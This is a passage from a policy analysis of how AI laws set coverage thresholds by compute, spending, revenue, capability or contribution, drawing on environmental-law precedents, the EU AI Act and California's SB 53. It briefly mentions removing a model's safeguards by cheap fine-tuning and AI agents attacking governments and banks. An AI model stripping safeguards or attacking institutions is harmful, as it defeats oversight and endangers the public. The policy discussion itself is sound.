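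This is decent evidence that rules on internal use have precedents, but weaker evidence of how regulators usually treat research, because Stix and colleagues deliberately focused on cases where oversight already existed. They also omit exemptions that matter to small actors. EPA generally presumes that a pesticide trial on no more than 10 acres of land doesn't need a permit, and the registration rules for toxins exclude small amounts under the control of a single investigator. AI rules that copied these regimes without the exemptions would cover many more researchers than the originals do.

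Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked a different question. They wanted to find out which US agencies would make the most useful case studies for people designing an AI regulator. They scored agencies on five measures:

- how many restrictions their regulations contain
- what share of their staff have doctorates
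- how heavily they have fined large companies
- how often their regulations mention risk assessment
- how often their regulations mention assessing uncertainty

EPA came first overall, scoring about twice as high as the second-placed Federal Reserve when the researchers took the size of the differences into account. One of the five experts they interviewed called EPA "just the best at risk regulation, period". Its regulations contained some 4.8 million restrictive terms, against about 600,000 for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It had also fined current members of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, more than $30 million on 52 occasions since 2000.

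Anderson-Samways and colleagues warn that the scores are only a way of choosing cases and do not endorse any agency's approach. Their caution is justified, since rules on hemp farming and on the use of train horns at level crossings also scored near the top, which they call "amusingly irrelevant" to AI. None of the five measures shows whether an agency's rules reach the people they were meant for. A regulation that wrongly covered every university would score just as high for its restrictions as one that covered only refineries, and might score higher after the agency added special provisions to fix the problem. The three highest-scoring EPA regulations all come under the Clean Air Act, whose permit thresholds are the clearest case of a number that came to apply beyond its original purpose.

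### Which repairs lasted

Quantity tiers have lasted longest, though they have been adjusted in both directions. In 1980 EPA exempted most businesses that produced less than 1,000 kg of hazardous waste a month from nearly all of the generator rules. Congress decided that this left too much waste unregulated, and in 1984 it told EPA to write rules for businesses producing between 100 and 1,000 kg a month, which is why the system has three categories. In 2016 EPA loosened the rules, allowing small and very small generators of every kind to produce extra waste in a one-off event, such as clearing out a storeroom, without moving up a category. This gave businesses such as dry cleaners relief similar to what universities received for clean-outs in 2008.

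Exemptions that leave a basic duty in place have also held up well. The research exemption for new chemicals has existed since the 1970s, and a company that relies on it still has to warn people and supervise the work. REACH's one-tonne exemption still requires precautions. If an exempt person turns out to be dangerous, they may have broken a duty that already applied to them.

Exemptions by type of institution have been less consistent. The academic laboratories rule was still in the federal code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Alternative Requirements for Hazardous Waste Determination and Accumulation of Unwanted Material*, but a laboratory whose owner is ineligible can't use it, even if it does the same kind of work as one that qualifies. The chemical security law had a more serious gap because Congress exempted public water systems. Some of them stored large amounts of chlorine, which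 is a poisonous gas when released, while a private plant with the same tanks had to report.

The 2002 Superfund relief remains law, and its limits reflect a judgement about harm that EPA had already tested as policy. One weakness is that the exemption for tiny amounts has a cutoff date, so a restaurant whose rubbish first went to a site after April 2001 has to rely on the exemption for ordinary rubbish instead.

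Reporting rules depend on people knowing that they are covered. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It had held far more ammonium nitrate than the amount that triggered a chemical security report to the Department of Homeland Security, but nobody had filed one. A report might not have prevented the disaster, since the programme dealt with terrorism and theft, not fire safety. But the depot was the sort of small rural business that a regulator could easily overlook, and without a report the threshold did not bring it to the department's attention.

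Raising a quantity threshold in waste law usually gives up a predictable amount of protection. If EPA exempted a thousand businesses that each produced 50 kg a month, at most 50 tonnes a month would escape the rules, and inspectors would know roughly where that waste was. A regulator that exempted a thousand small fine-tuners couldn't estimate the lost protection this way. Nearly all of them might be harmless, but one might publish a modified model that anyone could copy for as long as the file stayed online.

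## Proposals for redrawing the lines

People who want to change AI thresholds disagree first about what the law should measure. Some would look at a company's spending instead of a model's training compute. Others would keep compute but attach lighter duties to it, or move the line as models improve. Some would limit what a person owes by what they changed or why they did the work. Five hypothetical actors make the proposals easier to compare:

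- a large laboratory with billions in revenue, which spends $8 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP
- a small laboratory with 80 staff and no revenue, which spends $600 million of its investors' money a year and has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP
- a retailer with $20 billion in revenue, which spends about $7,000 on computing to fine-tune an open-weight model for customer service, adding 10^22 FLOP to the 2 × 10^26 that went into the original
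- a university group that has trained a general text model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP and published it
- a non-profit evaluator that, at a developer's request, fine-tunes an unreleased frontier model to see how easily its safeguards come off

### Counting a company's spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies based on their own characteristics rather than those of any one model. Its sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The clause counts only spending on models trained on broad data and meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it would exclude a car maker's spending on cameras that recognise pedestrians.

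One proposal compares AI development with banking. Financial products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, which is why many American banking rules depend on the bank's size. A drug changes little once it is on sale, so drug rules apply to each product.

Some dangers at an AI company have little to do with the size of any one model. An employee might sabotage the company's security systems, a foreign government might steal a training method, or the company might run hundreds of small models together, each far below any compute threshold.

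Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect compute to become harder to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and the law would have to specify whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, the compute used to run it might count as training. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, its compute might count toward a small model built on that design. Two states with the same 10^26 threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one and not the other.

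*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) treats such ambiguities as a reason to write better accounting standards. Its seven principles are meant to make cost and compute figures harder to game and more consistent between companies and jurisdictions, without discouraging developers from reducing risk. A spending test would need accounting standards too, since a company could book its AI researchers' salaries under another department.

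A company-wide rule would also make it unnecessary to define a new model. Laboratories often make models by fine-tuning or combining earlier ones, so a duty to report on each new model can lead to disputes about what counts as new. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered companies report at regular intervals on the abilities and dangers they have found, and report between those dates on any major decision likely to increase them. SB 53 leaves part of this question to large developers, whose safety frameworks must define when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

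A $1 billion test would exempt the small laboratory that the state laws cover. It would also make clear that the retailer and the evaluator are not covered, however a court counted compute. But it could newly cover a company that spent heavily on reinforcement learning or on many small models without crossing 10^26 FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

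#### The California report's objection

Bommasani and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in their report for California's governor. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), they caution against thresholds based on developers' properties, such as the number of employees, because these "may inadvertently ignore key players". They say training compute may be the "most attractive option". LawAI agreed in its comments on the draft, as long as the law combined compute with other measures.

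The warning holds for headcount, since the small laboratory has only 80 staff. It applies less to research spending, because nobody can train a large model without paying for it. But $1 billion is a high limit. At Heim and Koessler's prices, it would pay for 14 training runs of 10^26 FLOP, so the small laboratory could train several such models a year and pay its staff without ever being covered.

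Compute thresholds can also miss key developers. The California report lists eight noteworthy frontier models as of March 2025, including Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had estimated that only one of the eight, Grok-3, was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the limit. Courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in corporate, banking and labour law, and there are so few companies at the frontier that an attempt would be fairly obvious.

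They find it harder to answer the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because the most advanced models would bring new dangers. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resistant to attack, but the law would still not cover a small laboratory that spends less than $1 billion.

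#### Revenue, alone or combined

a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?* argues that revenue may be a better guide than compute or training cost to which companies are start-ups. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, so it gains from definitions that exempt more of them. The small laboratory would count as a start-up by this test, however much money it had raised.

If revenue alone decided who was covered, the retailer would need a safety framework for a $7,000 project. The university group might be covered too, because many large universities have incomes above $500 million. The state laws avoid both results by using revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties.

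A law could combine a company test with a compute test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think could be a sensible intermediate step. If it covered only developers that exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $1 billion in spending, it would exempt the retailer, but also the small laboratory. Anthropic's June framework combines a compute test with its financial tests in this way. If a law instead covered developers that exceeded either threshold, it would include the small laboratory, and also the retailer if a court added the original developer's compute to the retailer's own.

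### Testing everyone above a compute threshold

Like Heim and Koessler, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Only developers whose models proved dangerous in tests would have additional duties. The paper also recommends having a way to update the threshold.

This would free the film studio with the harmless model from lasting duties after one round of tests, and might free the small laboratory too, depending on its results. Under the state laws, a model's abilities don't affect which tier of duties its developer has.

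Because notifying and testing are lighter duties than a full safety regime, regulators could also set the filter lower, for example at 10^25 FLOP. That would bring in some capable models the state laws don't cover. It would also bring in companies such as Mistral and Nvidia, which by mid-2025 had trained models above 10^25 but none known to be above 10^26.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that capability rules discourage thorough testing. A compute filter reduces this problem because developers above it have to test, but they would still benefit from testing badly. Independent testers would help, though an 80-person laboratory would have to pay for them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, so duties that depend on tests of the finished model could come too late.

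### Moving the threshold with the frontier

*California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, says that SB 53's value will depend on how the state carries out the law and whether it keeps updating the definition of "frontier".

In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon reached the specified number, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. This history supports the California report's advice that policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as the number.

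A threshold set at 10% of the largest known training run would rise automatically as the largest run grew. Today it would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and would cover both laboratories. Once someone trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the small laboratory's model would fall below the threshold, though it would be as capable as before. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, that would take about eight months.

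The law could instead cover models that regulators don't yet understand. The LawAI paper calls this an epistemic element and compares it with the EPA's inventory of known chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators were familiar with its abilities and risks, and other rules could deal with the dangers they had found.

An epistemic test would exempt the developers of older models, and probably the retailer too if others had studied the open-weight model for months. But it could newly cover a small developer that used little compute and an unfamiliar training method. The LawAI paper warns that regulators would need either a proxy for unfamiliarity or a formal process for sorting models. The comparison with chemicals is also imperfect because a familiar model, unlike a substance on the inventory, can gain abilities through fine-tuning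 or better tools.

### A capability definition kept by a federal body

Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the US Commerce Department, define frontier models and regularly update the definition. The centre would consult industry and base the definition on abilities relevant to the risks these laws address. She also hopes this would stop the definitions in different laws from drifting apart.

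Her proposal would exempt harmless models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and extend regulation to dangerous ones trained with less, such as a distilled model that could still carry out a serious cyberattack. The university group would almost certainly remain exempt. Whether the small laboratory was covered would depend on what its model could do.

The retailer is a harder case. Its chatbot can presumably do nearly everything the original open-weight model could, so a test of abilities alone that classed the original as a frontier model would class the chatbot as one too. The law would still have to specify which company was responsible for the chatbot.

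Maldonado also wants the category to cover only a "relatively small number of models". That may conflict with a definition based on danger if many developers learn to build models that can help someone make a weapon. The centre would then have to choose between covering all the dangerous models and only the most advanced ones. The companies it consulted would know a lot about testing, but they would also benefit from a narrow definition.

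### Answering only for one's own change

Legislators could also scale a company's duties to what it contributed to a model. The EU does this when someone modifies an ordinary general-purpose model, but not when they modify a systemic-risk model. Under a wider version of the rule, the retailer would document the data it added and check whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's safeguards. The original developer would remain responsible for everything else.

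Basing developers' duties on their contribution to a model would end the risk that a company could take on a frontier developer's full duties through a tiny fine-tune. Who would be newly covered would depend on how the law measured contribution. For example, someone could spend $700 removing a model's safeguards and then publish it, adding a great deal of risk with almost no compute. A rule would cover that person if it measured the effect of the change rather than the compute used.

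However, it can be hard to tell how much each developer contributed to a danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models that are dangerous when used together. One is highly capable and can act on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, while the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. If different companies had built them, each company's share of the danger would be unclear. When one company modifies another's model, the original developer might also be in another country or out of business, leaving nobody responsible for most of the model.

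### Exemptions for research and testing

An exemption by purpose would cover the university group and the evaluator, but a company could try to pass off product development as research. Requiring researchers to publish their results would make the exemption useless to a company that wanted to keep its findings secret. A second condition, limiting who could have the model, would bar researchers from putting a dangerous one online. The university group would fail this condition because it has already published its model. A law could apply it only to models above some level of risk, and still require every exempt researcher to report serious incidents.

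California is turning evaluators into a regulated group. Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an audit bill defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership, academic institution, non-profit or corporation that "conducts a covered audit on behalf of a third party". Under that definition, an evaluator working for a developer would be an auditor if its work counted as a covered audit, but a volunteer who tested a model on their own behalf would not.

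In November 2026 a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended that the state license the organisations that audit AI companies and be able to revoke the licences. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also suggested that state officials assign auditors to companies. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Having the state assign auditors would relieve that pressure. But a university group that wanted to audit one model a year might decide that a licence was not worth the trouble.

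### The five actors under each rule

The table assumes that the largest known training run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP. "If cumulative" means the result holds only if the law adds the original developer's compute to that of whoever modifies the model.

| Rule | Large laboratory | Small laboratory | Retailer | University group | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws now | Full duties | Lighter duties | Full duties if cumulative, otherwise none | None | Lighter duties if cumulative, otherwise none |
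| EU AI Act now | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | No duties for the model | Copyright policy and training summary | Probably no duties for the model |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Revenue above $500 million as the only test | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered if the whole university's income counts | Not covered |
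| Compute above 10^26 *or* spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered if cumulative | Not covered | Covered if cumulative |
| Compute filter at 10^26, then tests | Must test; more duties if dangerous | Must test; more duties if dangerous | Must test if cumulative | Not covered | Must test if cumulative |
| Line at 10% of the largest run | Covered | Covered for now | Covered if cumulative | Not covered | Covered if cumulative |
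| Unfamiliar models only | Covered for new models | Covered for new models | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Depends on who counts as developer |
| Federal capability definition | Covered if its model has the listed abilities | Covered if its model has the listed abilities | Depends on who counts as developer | Almost certainly not covered | Depends on who counts as developer |
| Duties scaled to contribution | Full duties | Full duties for its own model | Its own change only | Its own model only | Its own change only |
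| Exemption for research and testing | No change | No change | No change | Exempt, with conditions | Exempt, with conditions |

For the retailer and the evaluator, the level of the threshold often matters less than whose compute or model counts toward it. A legislature could settle most of their cases by adding one sentence that specifies this, without changing the threshold. The small laboratory is a harder problem because deciding whether to cover it requires judging how much risk to accept from a company with few staff and a powerful model.

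### Who may change the numbers

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold by delegated act, for reasons that include better algorithms and more efficient hardware. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. The 10^23 criterion and the one-third rule are only guidance, so the Commission can change them without a delegated act.

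California considered giving officials similar power but did not. *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with a board's approval. A July 2025 Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 described a version that let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer. Under SB 53 as enacted, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year, and the legislature has to pass another law to adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the department does not appear to have published any as of early December 2026. Officials therefore could not on their own adopt Curl's plan to limit the law to companies with a substantial AI business.

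*California SB 53* (2025) contains the same finding as the separate Illinois bill, which leaves models from smaller companies or behind the frontier to possible later legislation. In California the finding is part of the law itself, so it is good evidence that legislators meant to leave most small developers alone for now. A start-up that had spent $700 on fine-tuning could cite it against the cumulative reading.

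#### Limits on US agencies

To change a regulation, a federal agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, issue a final rule and wait 30 to 60 days before the rule applies. The LawAI paper estimates that reaching a final rule takes several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several months. If the compute used in training runs grew fivefold a year, the largest runs would use 25 times as much by the end of a two-year process.

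Agencies can sometimes issue rules faster. In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the waiting period for a rule that stopped sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule.

The agency also needs clear authority. The May 2024 draft of SB 1047 covered every model as capable as a 10^26-FLOP model of 2024. If Congress did the same without saying who should work out the matching amount of compute each year, any figure the agency set would be easier to challenge in court after *Loper Bright*. Explicitly instructing the agency to define equivalent capability would largely solve this, but a narrow instruction might let it change the compute figure without letting it replace compute with another metric.

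A broad instruction could also fail because a court reads it narrowly. The LawAI paper describes a hypothetical law that tells the Commerce Department to set and update the "technical conditions" under which a model needs a licence. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years, until a new kind of system achieves the same abilities with little compute. If the department then added a capability test, a court might reject it under the major questions doctrine, because Congress had not clearly authorised licensing on such different and less objective grounds.

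The nondelegation doctrine also bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power entirely, but this limit is weak at present. Courts accept almost any guiding principle in the statute, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down laws only twice, both times in 1935. In a 2019 dissent, however, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued that Congress must make the policy decisions itself and leave agencies only the details. If a majority adopted that view, an open-ended power to decide what "frontier" means could be invalid. Maldonado's proposal would therefore be legally safer if Congress named the harms it was concerned about, listed the measures the centre could use, and decided whether the category should depend on how dangerous models are or how advanced they are.

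If the executive branch has no rule it can adjust, it may turn to older powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, then dropped the restriction a few weeks later after informal talks. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, see this as a poor substitute for legislation and want Congress to create a new expert agency. They think laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but will not address related problems such as market concentration and surveillance.

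### When the duties grow and the line stays

The effect of a badly placed threshold depends on the duties attached to it. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's SB 53 as a way of producing evidence for later policy. It lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. As long as a small laboratory's duties consist mostly of publishing and reporting, covering it by mistake places little burden on it.

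Newsom's panel recommended much heavier duties. Companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut a model down in an emergency, and the state could order a shutdown. Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days now. An 80-person laboratory could publish a short report on its website fairly easily, but meeting all these requirements would be expensive. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of this is law and that the legislature returns on 7 December 2026.

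Accounts of the recommendations differ on whom they would cover. Random Lengths News writes that "all AI companies" would have to meet the state's baseline standards, while Wiblin writes that "every major AI company" would be under continuing oversight. The difference may be only loose wording, but if legislators enacted the first version, a start-up selling a restaurant-booking chatbot would have to meet standards designed after AI agents had attacked governments and banks.

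The panel also wants the state to be able to limit the use of AI to develop better AI. According to Wiblin, this would mean capping how much compute a company could devote to such work. The cap would apply to a whole company's activity, so it could affect a laboratory that had never trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Officials would have to decide whether a human researcher who uses a coding assistant all day is doing automated research, and whether the cap applies to a university group that runs its experiments with AI agents.
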